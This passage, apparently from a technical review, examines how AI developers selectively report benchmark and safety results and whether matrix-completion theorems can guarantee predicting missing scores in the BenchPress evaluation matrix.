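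The most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A matrix built from these announcements alone would therefore have a few relatively full columns and many nearly empty ones.

If only one developer uses a benchmark, it can link that developer's models to rivals' models only if the developer also reports the rivals' scores. OpenAI reported no rivals' scores for the two long-input tests in its GPT-6 Astra announcement. The raw BenchPress data contain many rarely used benchmarks. The dataset card for the *benchpress score matrix*, the public release of those data, lists at least 15 benchmarks taken from the model card for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, a document in which the developer describes the model and its test results. None of the 15 passed the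 filter for the 84-by-133 matrix.

Baack and colleagues left out model cards and technical papers, where developers often publish further results, so the benchmarks developers report probably overlap more than the study's figures suggest. The counts show that developers choose very different sets of benchmarks. Because the study didn't look at how well the models did on them, it can't show whether a low score makes a benchmark less likely to appear.

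### Safety and social-impact results

None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias, potential harms or safety problems such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. At least one of the five most popular general-knowledge benchmarks appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. Baack and colleagues note that developers typically put safety results in model cards, so a fair comparison has to include them.

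Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, did include them. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind training data and content moderation. They scored a report on each subject: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a detailed account.

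Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for these subjects, so nearly all of them had something to report, whereas a developer's report got a zero for each subject it left out. Even without the comparison, companies' scores were low, averaging 0.95 for sensitive content, 0.74 for bias, 0.29 for privacy and 0.12 for labour, all below the score for a vague mention.

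Reporting has also become less detailed, though not steadily. The average score over all seven subjects was 1.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.28 for the 22 released in the second quarter of 2025, then 0.66 for the next quarter's 11. Different developers release models in different quarters, which could explain some of the change, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta got the full 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 0 for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 and 1 for Llama 4. Meta probably knew how to produce detailed bias results for the later models, since it had published them before.

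Together, the two studies leave little doubt that developers publish capability results far more often than safety and social-impact results, but neither study counted both in the same documents, so they don't give a ratio. Some of the missing information, such as emissions or the pay of content moderators, would not fit in an evaluation matrix. For the safety tests that would fit, a predictor has fewer published scores to learn from than for capability tests.

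### Who supplied the BenchPress scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two seemingly conflicting accounts of where their scores come from. In the text, they write that roughly half come from a source other than the company that made the model. In a figure caption, they write that about four in five come from "the model provider's own materials", and the rest from leaderboards and third-party aggregators.

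Rivals' comparison tables could explain the difference. When Anthropic publishes a score for an OpenAI model, the score comes from a developer's document, but not from the model's own developer. Both figures can be right if the caption counts all developers' documents together. About half of the 2,604 scores (roughly 1,300) would then come from the model's own developer, 30% (roughly 780) from other developers, and 20% (roughly 520) from leaderboards and aggregators.

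The researchers' method of collecting data supports this reading. They took competitors' scores from each launch document and labelled each source by type, such as "official blog", without specifying whose blog. When two sources of the same type disagreed, they kept the more recent one, so a rival's later launch post could replace the developer's own figure. But they never give this explanation, and the caption, taken literally, contradicts it. The "half" may instead describe the scores before the researchers removed sparse rows and columns. Anyone could settle the question with the released data, which list the model's provider, the type of source and the web address for every score.

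If rivals did supply about 30% of the scores, a developer only partly controls which cells in its models' rows are filled. It can leave out a poor result, but a competitor with access to the model can run the same test and publish the score.

### Routes to an empty cell

A cell can be empty for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same cell.

| Reason | Does it depend on the missing score? | Evidence that it happens |
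|---|---|---|
| Convention | Mostly no | Strong |
| Benchmark newer than the model | No | Strong |
| Saturated benchmark | On the expected score | Moderate |
| Cost | Possibly, through the model's general strength | Weak |
| Missing feature, such as image input | No, because there is no score | Clear, but nobody has counted the cells |
| Private benchmark | Not for outsiders, who cannot run it | Clear, but nobody has counted the cells |
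| A rival's choice of baseline | Possibly | Strong for the choice, weak for the motive |
| Withholding a poor result | Yes | Some direct evidence, frequency unknown |

**Convention.** Developers tend to report the tests that their customers and competitors expect, and these differ by region. In Baack and colleagues' popularity ranking, GPQA Diamond is first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. MMMLU, a translated general-knowledge test, is eighth among Western developers and 45th among Chinese ones. Doubts about a benchmark's quality seem to have less influence. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of that exam in the 2025 announcements came after the report.

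Convention is a weaker explanation for the 36 benchmarks that developers built or helped build and then used on their own models. A company is likely to build tests for skills it is working on, so its models might do better on those tests than their other scores suggest. If so, the choice of benchmark would depend on the residual even if the company never hid a result.

All 12 strategic-planning benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were published that year. A model from 2024 can have a score on them only if somebody goes back and tests it, and whether anybody does is unrelated to how well the model would score.

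Developers may also stop reporting old benchmarks because they are saturated, meaning that most strong models score near the maximum and another high score no longer sets a model apart. MMLU, which dates from 2020, is the most often reported benchmark among fully open-source models, but ranks sixth among models with downloadable weights and 35th among closed models. Saturation is a plausible explanation because closed models include many of the strongest, although the groups may differ in other ways. The missing MMLU scores would mostly be high, but no higher than the models' other results imply, so these gaps should do little harm to a predictor that accounts for general strength.

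**Cost.** Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. In Vending-Bench 2, for example, a model runs a simulated business for a simulated year. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the reported score is the average of five runs. A developer might run such a test on its best model and skip the smaller ones. The gaps would then depend on the models' general strength, which can be estimated from their other scores. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these researchers measured how many cells are empty because of cost.

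A text-only model cannot take a test that requires looking at images. The dataset card for the *benchpress score matrix* flags benchmarks that need image or audio input, but BenchPress fills every empty cell, including those for models that cannot take the test. Such a cell has no true score, so the prediction can't be right or wrong. At best, it estimates what a similar model that accepts the required input would score.

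Private tests are different because a missing cell could have a true score. The raw data include Expert-SWE, OpenAI's internal software engineering benchmark. Other companies can't run it on their models, but OpenAI could run it on any of those models it can access.

When a developer chooses which competitors to include in a launch post, it also decides which cells to fill in its rivals' rows. It often knows the rivals' scores when it chooses. If it preferred comparisons that its own model wins, the published scores for rivals would tend to be low, whereas hiding its own poor results makes its own published scores too high. The two effects could partly cancel out in a matrix that includes both kinds of scores, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

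The comparison tables show that developers choose baselines, but not why they choose them. OpenAI, for example, published a comparison in which its GPT-6 Astra scored lower than Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

The most direct evidence that developers withhold poor results comes from interviews that Reuel and colleagues held with developers' staff in September 2025. Asked about environmental reporting, one interviewee from a for-profit developer said that companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that their company downplays bias because of the political climate. These comments come from a few people and concern social-impact reporting, so it is unclear how far they apply to coding or mathematics scores. They also do not show that a bad result existed, since a company that expects an embarrassing result may never run the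 test. One of the same interviewees said that developers often run evaluations only when they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required.

A 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, cited in Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that selective reporting of results for commercial models had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. This capability leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. None of this evidence shows what share of the empty cells in a matrix like BenchPress's hide a poor score, and that share determines how much bias withholding causes.

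### Evidence against selective reporting

If developers often misrepresented their results, one might expect their published scores to be too high. Epoch AI checked for this on GPQA Diamond by comparing published scores with its own runs for the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published | Epoch AI's run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
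| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the published scores and Epoch AI's scores is statistically significant. But Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score would have to be off by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. For the other seven models, the developer's score is higher than Epoch AI's in six cases and 1.1 points higher on average. That is about one standard error of the average, so chance could easily explain it.

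This is good evidence that developers did not greatly inflate their scores on this benchmark. It is also evidence against developers running the test many times and publishing the best run, since their figures would then be clearly higher than an outsider's rerun. But a developer can also leave out a benchmark because the model does worse on it than its other scores suggest. The comparison cannot detect this, because a rerun would give the same low score. GPQA Diamond is also the most popular benchmark among Western developers, so leaving it out would attract more attention than leaving out an obscure test.

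Kearns examined missing results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models on six benchmarks. Of its 4,576 models, 181 (4%) lacked complete results. Kearns found no relationship between these gaps and a model's size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models.

However, developers had little control over those gaps. The leaderboard's organisers ran the same tests on every submitted model with public software, and made the results public and permanent to discourage selective reporting. A developer could leave out a whole row by not submitting a model, but could not delete a bad score after submitting one. The finding therefore shows that gaps can be harmless when one organisation runs all the tests. It does not apply to scores that developers select themselves, and leaderboards and aggregators together supply only about a fifth of the BenchPress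 matrix.

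## Recovery guarantees for a fixed set of observed cells

The best-known recovery theorems assume that the observed cells are a random sample, which they aren't when developers choose which results to report. A smaller group of theorems takes the set of observed cells as fixed and gives conditions under which nuclear norm minimisation recovers any suitable matrix from those cells. These conditions are much stricter than the ones for random sampling, and one of the published theorems is false as stated.

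### What random sampling guarantees

Later work usually takes a theorem that Benjamin Recht published in 2011 as its standard. As Lee and colleagues restate it, the theorem concerns an n₁-by-n₂ matrix of rank r with coherence at most μ₀, whose observed cells are a uniform random sample without noise. Nuclear norm minimisation recovers the whole matrix exactly, with high probability, once the number of observed cells reaches a constant times

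μ₀ r (n₁ + n₂) log²(max(n₁, n₂))

A rank-r matrix has roughly r(n₁ + n₂) free parameters, so ignoring coherence and the constant, the theorem requires only a logarithmic factor more scores than there are parameters. Random sampling always needs some such factor, because otherwise some rows are likely to be empty, and no method can recover an empty row. For example, if 1,000 models have an average of five observed cells each, placed at random, about seven models will have none.

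*Optimal Matrix Completion* (Hariri, 2026) reduced the number of observed cells needed for n-by-n matrices to order μ₀ r n log n, and proved that no method can succeed with a lower order when μ₀ r log n is small compared with n. The proof checker Lean has verified both results.

These theorems describe how the requirement grows with the size of the matrix, and their constants can be very large. *Deterministic Completion of Rectangular Matrices Using Asymmetric Ramanujan Graphs* (Burnwal and Vidyasagar, 2020) gives Recht's bound with its constant, 32. For a rank-2 matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, even with the best possible coherence, the bound requires more than 430,000 random draws from 11,172 cells. Draws can repeat, but that many would almost certainly cover every cell, leaving nothing to predict. Hariri's constant is 2³⁸, so that theorem does not apply to tables with fewer than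 about 8 trillion rows and columns.

In 2010, Emmanuel Candès and Yaniv Plan extended the guarantee to noisy scores. With the same order of observed cells, the total error (the square root of the sum of squared errors over all cells) is at most

4δ √(C min(n₁, n₂) / p) + 2δ

where p is the share of cells observed, δ is the total misfit allowed on the observed cells and C is a constant.

### Choosing the pattern before or after the matrix

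Hariri's theorem assumes that the pattern of observed cells is drawn at random after the matrix is fixed. It shows that most patterns allow recovery of any given matrix, but not that any one pattern works for every matrix. Suppose there are 1,000 possible matrices and 1,000 possible patterns, and pattern 1 fails only on matrix 1, pattern 2 only on matrix 2, and so on. A random pattern then succeeds on any given matrix with probability 99.9%, but every pattern fails on one matrix, and someone who knows the matrix can always pick the pattern that fails.

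A developer is partly in that person's position, since it knows many of the scores when it decides which to publish. In *Universal Matrix Completion*, Bhojanapalli and Jain (2014) sought what they call a universal guarantee, which requires one fixed Ω to work for every matrix that meets the conditions, including the worst one an opponent could choose after seeing Ω. If Ω has this property, it does not matter why anyone chose those cells.

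Such a guarantee needs a stronger assumption about the matrix. Bhojanapalli and Jain prove that for any pattern of observed cells covering a quarter of a square matrix, there is a rank-2 matrix with low coherence that no method can recover from those cells. A simplified version of their construction has 1,000 models and 1,000 benchmarks, half of each devoted to law and half to coding. A model scores 100 on benchmarks in its own field and 0 on the rest. The table has rank 2 and a coherence of 1, the lowest possible. Suppose one law model has results on 200 benchmarks, all in coding. Its known scores are all 0, as they would be if it were bad at everything, so they can't be used to infer its law scores, however well connected the graph is.

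Under random sampling, 200 cells would practically never all land in the wrong field. A universal guarantee has to cover any combination of observed cells and matrix where this happens, or exclude it by assumption.

### Patterns with equal degrees

The earliest of these theorems require every model to have the same degree, d₁, and every benchmark to have the same degree, d₂. The table G represents the pattern, with 1 in each observed cell and 0 elsewhere. Under this condition, the first layer of G's singular value decomposition has p in every cell, and its singular value σ₁ is √(d₁d₂). The remaining layers describe how unevenly the observed cells are spread, and the second singular value, σ₂, measures the largest of these layers. The spectral gap is the difference between σ₁ and σ₂.

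In a 100-by-100 table with 50 observed cells in every row and column, σ₁ is 50. If the observed cells form two separate blocks, σ₂ is also 50, so there is no gap between σ₁ and σ₂. If they are scattered as though at random, σ₂ is about 10. Ramanujan graphs are equal-degree graphs in which σ₂ is at most √(d₁ − 1) + √(d₂ − 1), which is close to the smallest possible value in a large sparse graph.

Besides ordinary incoherence, which these papers label A1, Bhojanapalli and Jain assume a stronger condition, A2. It applies to every possible set S of d₂ models:

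‖ (1/p) Σ Uᵢ Uᵢᵀ − I ‖ ≤ θ

The sum runs over the models in S, Uᵢ is the list of model i's scaled traits, I is the r-by-r identity matrix, and the double bars stand for the largest singular value. The same condition must hold for every set of d₁ benchmarks and their weights. With one factor, the condition means the average squared trait in any such set of models is within a fraction θ of the average over all models.

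A2 excludes the law and coding table, where θ is at least 1 because the 200 coding benchmarks carry no information about the law factor. It also excludes much more typical tables. If half the models have a trait of 80 and half have a trait of 50, the average squared trait of the weaker half is 44% below the overall average, so θ is at least 0.44 whenever a benchmark has scores for half the models or fewer. As with ordinary incoherence, nobody can verify A2 from a partial table.

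Bhojanapalli and Jain's first theorem, for square matrices, needs only ordinary incoherence. It applies to the approximation made by putting 0 in every missing cell and dividing every observed score by p. The largest singular value of the difference between this approximation and the true matrix is at most Cμ₀r/√d times the largest singular value of the true matrix. Here d is the common degree and C is σ₂/√d, which is at most 2 for a Ramanujan graph. The approximation improves with more observed cells per row.

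They claim in their second theorem that recovery is exact if θ is at most 1/6 and d is at least 36C²μ₀²r². The number of observed cells needed would then grow as nr², without a logarithmic factor, because equal degrees rule out empty rows.

Burnwal and Vidyasagar found an error in the proof of this second theorem. One step replaces the overlap between two models in directions outside the matrix's factors with their overlap in the factors themselves. The two overlaps have the same size for two different models, but not for a model paired with itself. With 1,000 models, rank 2 and a coherence of 1.5, a model's self-overlap is at most 0.003 in the factors and at least 0.997 outside them. Correcting the step can add a term about 330 times as large as the limit the proof relies on. The proof therefore does not establish the theorem, although the theorem may still be true.

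Burnwal and Vidyasagar then proved a weaker theorem that avoids the faulty step. It combines the unevenness of the pattern with the rank and coherence of the matrix in a single number:

γ = μ₀ r σ₂ / σ₁

Nuclear norm minimisation recovers the matrix exactly if θ + γ is less than 1 and

γ + √( r(θ² + γ²) / (p(1 − θ − γ)) ) < 1

One worked example uses a square matrix with rank 2, a coherence of 1.5 and θ = 0.1. With 800 observed cells in every row, γ is 0.21, and the theorem applies only if those cells make up at least 26% of the row. With 500 observed cells per row, γ is 0.27 and the required share rises to 48.5%. Bhojanapalli and Jain's condition would require 1,296 observed cells per row.

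For a Ramanujan graph, γ² is about 4μ₀²r²/d, so p has to exceed roughly 4μ₀²r³/d. Burnwal and Vidyasagar conclude that the degree has to be of order r³. The required degree also grows with n, because p is d/n and so d² has to exceed about 4μ₀²r³n. Lee and colleagues accordingly conclude that the number of observed cells must be at least of order (nr)^1.5, which grows much faster than n log n.

In simulations, matrices could be recovered from far fewer observed cells than the theorem requires. Burnwal and Vidyasagar used Ramanujan patterns to choose the observed cells in a 1,092-by-1,092 table, then tested nuclear norm minimisation on 100 random matrices of each rank. It recovered all 100 almost perfectly up to about rank 62 with 198 observed cells per row, rank 75 with 230, and rank 102 with 294. Observing about three times as many cells per row as the rank was therefore enough. Above those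 ranks, the success rate fell from 100% to zero within two or three ranks. Random patterns gave nearly the same results. With 294 cells per row and the μ₀ and θ of the worked example, the theorem guarantees recovery only for rank 1.

Part of this gap arises because the theorem has to cover the worst matrix that A2 permits, while the simulations use random matrices, which are very unlikely to contain anything like the law model tested only on coding. The proof also uses quite loose bounds, as its authors acknowledge. The simulations are encouraging for matrices whose structure is unrelated to the pattern of observed cells, but that condition is doubtful when developers choose which cells to report.

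Predictors such as BenchPress fit traits and weights directly rather than minimising the nuclear norm. Xu, Li and Lin (2024) prove a guarantee for a method closer to these in *Nonconvex Deterministic Matrix Completion by Projected Gradient Descent Methods*. The method starts from the leading layers of the rescaled observed table and improves the traits and weights by gradient descent. It needs on the order of κ²nr³ cells, where κ is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one, so a dominant general factor raises the requirement. The variance shares in the 42-model block described earlier would make κ² about 13. The theorem still requires equal degrees and A2, and doesn't cover the alternating least squares that BenchPress uses.

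### How the proofs work

Suppose another table fits every observed score. It differs from the true matrix M by a table Z that is 0 in every observed cell. Part of Z adjusts M's existing traits and weights, which can lower the nuclear norm, and the rest adds new factors, which raise it. Nuclear norm minimisation returns M if the rise is larger than the fall for every such Z.

The proof limits the fall by showing that when a table is built from M's factors, its observed part, once rescaled, stays close to the whole table. A large adjustment to the existing factors would therefore show up in the observed cells. Z is 0 in those cells, so the new factors would have to cancel the adjustment there, which means the adjustment can't be much larger than the new factors.

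The same closeness limits how far an adjustment Z of a given size can lower the nuclear norm. The reduction depends on the overlap between Z and UVᵀ, which is M with all its non-zero singular values set to 1. Z is 0 in every observed cell and the rescaled observed part of UVᵀ is 0 in every missing cell, so the two have no overlap. Only the small difference between UVᵀ and its rescaled observed part can contribute to the reduction.

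In the simplest case, M has rank 1 and, ignoring signs, its traits are all the same size and so are its weights. The difference between M and its rescaled observed part is then exactly σ₂/σ₁ times the size of M. In the 100-by-100 example, that is 20% of M's size for the scattered pattern and 100% for the two separate blocks.

Together, these limits imply that the nuclear norm rises by at least the sum of the new factors' singular values multiplied by 1 − γ − √( r(θ² + γ²) / (p(1 − θ − γ)) ). Burnwal and Vidyasagar's condition makes this multiplier positive.

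Recht's proof for random patterns shrinks the square-root term by repeating the approximation, correcting the leftover error each time. Burnwal and Vidyasagar show that the repeated corrections also shrink the error within M's factors when the pattern is fixed. They could not show that the part outside those factors stays small, which the faulty step in Bhojanapalli and Jain's proof was meant to show. They therefore used a single round, which is why their theorem needs so many more cells.

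### Patterns with unequal degrees

Real tables don't have equal degrees, and Lee and colleagues set out to cover any pattern. They describe the observation graph with three numbers. Two of them measure how much the degrees vary:

ξ₁ = √( Σ (degree of model i − mean model degree)² / n₂ )

ξ₂ = √( Σ (degree of benchmark j − mean benchmark degree)² / n₁ )

The first sum is over all models and the second is over all benchmarks, and both numbers are 0 when the degrees are equal. The third number, ψ, is the larger of two values. The first is the average of the largest model degree and the largest benchmark degree, minus the graph's algebraic connectivity. The second is the same quantity for the complement graph, which joins every model to the benchmarks it has no score on.

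For the 100-by-100 table made of two separate blocks, the largest degrees are 50 and the algebraic connectivity is 0, so ψ is 50. For the scattered pattern, the connectivity is about 40 and ψ is about 10.

Lee and colleagues' Theorem 7 covers exact scores in a rectangular matrix. It has the same inequality as Burnwal and Vidyasagar's theorem, but with a new definition of γ:

γ = μ₀ r (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ψ) √(n₁n₂) / |Ω|

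where |Ω| is the number of observed cells. For a square table with equal degrees, the two definitions agree. With the two separate blocks, γ is μ₀r, which is never below 1, so the theorem correctly refuses to certify a disconnected table. With the scattered pattern, γ is about 0.2μ₀r.

Ordinary incoherence (A1) stays the same, but A2 is stricter because it must now hold for every set of models whose size is between the smallest and largest benchmark degrees, and likewise for sets of benchmarks. Since the scaling factor 1/p is the same for all these sets, A2 limits how much the degrees can vary. Averaged over all sets of k models, the scaled sum in A2 is the identity matrix multiplied by k/(mean benchmark degree). The sum for some set must be at least as far from the identity as this average. So if some benchmark has 50% more scores than the mean, θ is at least 0.5 for any matrix.

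For a rank-2 table with a quarter of its cells observed, the inequality fails once θ exceeds 0.30, even if γ is 0. To satisfy it, every benchmark's number of scores must be within 30% of the average number per benchmark, and every model's within 30% of the average number per model. Theorem 7 is stated for any pattern of observed cells, but it can apply only when the number of scores is fairly similar across benchmarks and across models.

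Most evaluation matrices are also not square, which makes ψ larger. In a 100-by-200 table with every score known, each model has degree 200 and each benchmark has degree 100, so the two degrees average 150. The algebraic connectivity is 100, so ψ is 50, and at rank 2 γ is at least 0.71. The left side of the inequality is then about 2.6, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a rank-2 table even when nothing is missing. This happens at rank 2 whenever one side is more than about 1.43 times as long as the other. For the 84-by-133 score matrix, the ratio is 1.58.

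Replacing ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ψ in the formula for γ with the largest singular value of the pattern table G, after subtracting p from every cell, removes this penalty. The proof uses the sum only as an upper limit on this value, so the same proof gives a stronger theorem. Anyone who has the pattern can compute the value. It is 0 for a fully observed table of any shape and σ₂ for equal degrees, as in Burnwal and Vidyasagar's version. The restriction on degrees in A2 remains.

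The proof also uses A2 only for sets that occur in the pattern, such as the models with a score on a particular benchmark. An assumption limited to these sets would be easier to satisfy, but whether a given table satisfied it would still depend on the unknown traits and weights.

Theorem 8 extends the result to noisy scores. It assumes independent errors of typical size σ, requires the left side of the inequality to be at most 1/2, and gives the same error bound as Candès and Plan's theorem, with δ at least 4σ√|Ω|. For a table with 100 rows and at least as many columns, the bound allows a root-mean-square error of 160σ per cell, even if the constant C is only 1. If the noise is one point, that is 160 points, which exceeds the maximum score of 100.

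The bound is so loose partly because the proof uses only the total size of the errors on the observed scores. It allows for the worst possible combination of errors and ignores the tendency of independent errors to average out. Burnwal and Vidyasagar's version assumes only a limit on the total size of the errors, so it holds even if every published score is slightly too high, but in that case its bound is too weak to be useful in practice.

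### The stronger claim for symmetric matrices

For symmetric matrices, Lee and colleagues' Theorem 5 drops A2 altogether. Rows and columns then have the same degrees, so ξ₁ and ξ₂ are one number, ξ. The theorem claims exact recovery under ordinary incoherence whenever

|Ω| > 3 μ₀ n r (2ξ + ψ)

When the degrees are equal and the spectral gap is large, this comes to order nr² cells, the rate Bhojanapalli and Jain had claimed. Theorem 6 is the version for noisy scores.

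A variant of the law and coding table contradicts Theorem 5. Let the rows and columns be the same 1,000 models, half in law and half in coding. A cell is 100 if its two models share a field and 0 otherwise. This table is symmetric, with rank 2 and a coherence of 1. Suppose every row has 200 observed cells, none on the diagonal, scattered well enough that ψ is below 30. The theorem's condition holds, because 200 is more than 6 × 30. But the fields can be assigned so that all 200 observed cells of one law model are in coding columns. Replacing that model's row and column with zeros changes no observed cell but lowers the nuclear norm from 100,000 to 99,900. Nuclear norm minimisation therefore does not return the true table.

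The proof fails because it splits a symmetric table into only two parts, one built from M's factors and one unrelated to them. This split omits the cross terms, which combine one of M's factors with a new one. Theorem 6 relies on the same split, but the rectangular theorems include the cross terms and don't have this problem.

Lee and colleagues left open whether the rectangular result could be improved to match the symmetric one. The example of the law model tested only on coding shows that a universal theorem needs more than ordinary incoherence. A proof of the nr² rate with A2 may still be possible, but Lee and colleagues describe that as unclear.

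### Tests on simulated and real patterns

Lee and colleagues tested how well their graph quantities ξ and ψ predict successful recovery, using random symmetric 500-by-500 matrices of ranks 10, 20 and 30. They divided the rows and columns into two clusters and varied the chance of observing a cell within a cluster and between clusters. For a given number of observed cells, recovery succeeded less often as 2ξ + ψ rose. When they plotted the success rate against |Ω| / (μ₀r(2ξ + ψ)), the curves for different ranks nearly coincided. Tests on 500-by-250 matrices gave similar results.

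They take this as evidence that the condition in Theorem 5 is necessary and tight. It does suggest that, for random matrices, the ratio captures most of what matters for recovery. But testing random matrices would not reveal the counterexample above, which needs a particular match between the matrix and the pattern of observed cells. The cluster design also gives all rows similar degrees on average, so the experiment mainly tests ψ and provides little evidence about ξ.

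In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues took only the patterns of observed cells from four real collections of ratings, two of them from the film site MovieLens, and filled the matrices with artificial rank-1 values without noise. They compared the results of nuclear norm minimisation on each real pattern with those on random patterns of about the same density. The errors in the table are relative to the size of the matrix. The γ columns follow from their published graph numbers and assume the most favourable case, μ₀r = 1.

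| Collection | Cells observed | γ, real pattern | γ, random patterns | Error, real pattern | Error, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 6.3% | 14.2 | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.000025 |
| MovieLens 1M | 4.2% | 19.0 | 5.5 | 0.31 | 0.000032 |
| Flixster | 0.3% | 22.3 | 3.3 | 0.56 | 0.062 |
| Douban | 1.5% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.017 | 0.000018 |

With the number of observed cells, the rank and the noise held constant, the real MovieLens 100K pattern gave an error of 23%, while the random patterns gave almost none. This is the clearest evidence in these papers that the number of observed cells is not enough to judge whether a table can be recovered. In each of the four collections, the real pattern has a higher γ and a larger error than the random patterns.

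However, γ is above 1 in every row, including those where recovery was almost perfect, so Theorem 7 guarantees recovery in none of these cases. γ also ranks the cases poorly across collections, since random Flixster patterns have a lower γ than random MovieLens ones but a far larger error. Much of the excess in γ comes from the shape penalty. MovieLens 100K has 943 users and 1,682 films, and γ is at least 4.3 for any arrangement of 100,000 observed cells in a table of that shape. Using the singular value of the pattern directly would reduce γ for the random patterns to about 0.2. The inequality would still fail, but only narrowly if θ were close to 0.

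The errors on the real patterns may come from the predictor rather than from missing information. If the MovieLens graph is connected, the two-by-two rule would recover these noise-free rank-1 tables exactly, so the 23% error would be a weakness of nuclear norm minimisation on that pattern.

### Results with other assumptions

Several later papers avoid some of these conditions by changing the problem. *Sufficient conditions for bipartite rigidity, symmetric completability and hyperconnectivity of graphs* (2025) addresses only whether the observed cells determine the matrix. It proves that they do for almost every matrix of a given rank if the graph stays connected after the removal of any set of dots up to a size that depends on the rank. Degrees don't have to be equal. But the paper gives no method for finding the matrix and no bound on the effect of noise.

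Some scores in a table may be badly wrong, for example because of a copying mistake. Wang (2024), in *Robust Matrix Completion with Deterministic Sampling via Convex Optimization*, proves that a variant of nuclear norm minimisation can recover a square matrix from a fixed pattern even when a small fraction of the observed entries have errors of any size. The errors must have random locations and signs, unlike those that result from selective reporting. The pattern must also meet several conditions. One is that when a table built from the true matrix's factors is reduced to its missing cells and fitted again with the same factors, the largest entry of the fit must be smaller than that of the original table. An analyst can't check this from the graph alone because it depends on the factors.

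*Entry-Specific Bounds for Low-Rank Matrix Completion under Highly Non-Uniform Sampling* (2024) describes other work that bounds a weighted average of the errors, or the error in a single cell, instead of requiring every cell to be recovered correctly.

Cosse (2026), in *Infinite families of graphs and stable completion of arbitrary matrices, Part I*, removes the need to assume incoherence by choosing which cells are observed. The observed cells form staircase-like paths across the table, so the missing cells can be filled in one after another. At rank 2, each step uses a three-by-three block with one unknown cell. The block's determinant must be zero, which normally leaves only one possible value for that cell. Cosse shows that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a type of convex optimisation, can fill in all the missing cells this way, and that small errors in the known scores then cause only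 limited errors in the result. The size of the computation grows as a power of the number of cells, and for an 84-by-133 table the third power is already about 1.4 trillion. An institute planning which tests to run could choose such a pattern, but a table compiled from developers' announcements is unlikely to contain one.

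## Checking the guarantee's conditions on a public score matrix

Lee and colleagues' Theorem 7 is the recovery theorem for fixed patterns that covers rectangular tables with unequal degrees, so it is the natural choice for the 84-by-133 matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled. Neither group applied the theorem to this matrix. The calculations below do so at rank 2, using the published counts and assuming the most favourable value for anything the counts don't determine.

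The theorem promises exact recovery if

γ + √( r(θ² + γ²) / (p(1 − θ − γ)) ) < 1

Here γ grows with the rank, the coherence and the unevenness of the pattern, θ comes from condition A2, and p is the share of cells observed, 0.233. The formula also requires θ + γ to be below 1, so the theorem does not apply if either number is 1 or more.

### A test that needs only the number of scores

The matrix has 11,172 cells and 2,604 scores, which leaves 8,568 empty cells. These form the complement graph.

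1. In the complement graph, the mean degree is 8,568 / 84 = 102 for models and 8,568 / 133 = 64.4 for benchmarks.
2. The largest degree on each side is at least the mean, so the average of the two largest is at least (102 + 64.4) / 2 = 83.2.
3. The algebraic connectivity can't exceed the smallest degree, which is a whole number no greater than 64.4. It is therefore at most 64.
4. ψ is at least the difference, 83.2 − 64 = 19.2.
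5. With ξ₁ and ξ₂ at 0 and coherence at 1, their lowest possible values, γ is at least 2 × 19.2 × √11,172 / 2,604 = 1.56.

The theorem requires γ to be below 1. These steps don't depend on which cells hold the scores, so no choice of 2,604 cells in a table of this shape would satisfy this condition.

The 1.56 depends on favorable assumptions. BenchPress's complete predictions can have rank 4 once they include the averages, which would double γ. Setting coherence to 1 is probably more realistic than the rank assumption. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the benchmark weights on the first factor range from 0.042 to 0.097, whereas equal weights would all be 0.087. The reported weights give the factor a coherence of about 1.25 on the benchmark side, although they come from a table that the rank-2 method had already completed.

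Two things drive the result. At rank 2, the lower limit on γ is roughly the ratio of missing to observed cells, multiplied by the difference between the table's two sides and divided by the square root of their product. For the May 2026 matrix, that is 3.3 × 0.46, or about 1.5. (Rounding the connectivity down to a whole number accounts for the rest.)

Both parts got worse in the August 2026 update, which added 2,301 scores to the filtered matrix but left a larger share of its entries missing and made it less square. The updated matrix has 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 scores. The mean degrees in its complement graph are 215 for models and 109.6 for benchmarks, so ψ is at least 53.3 and γ is at least 3.9.

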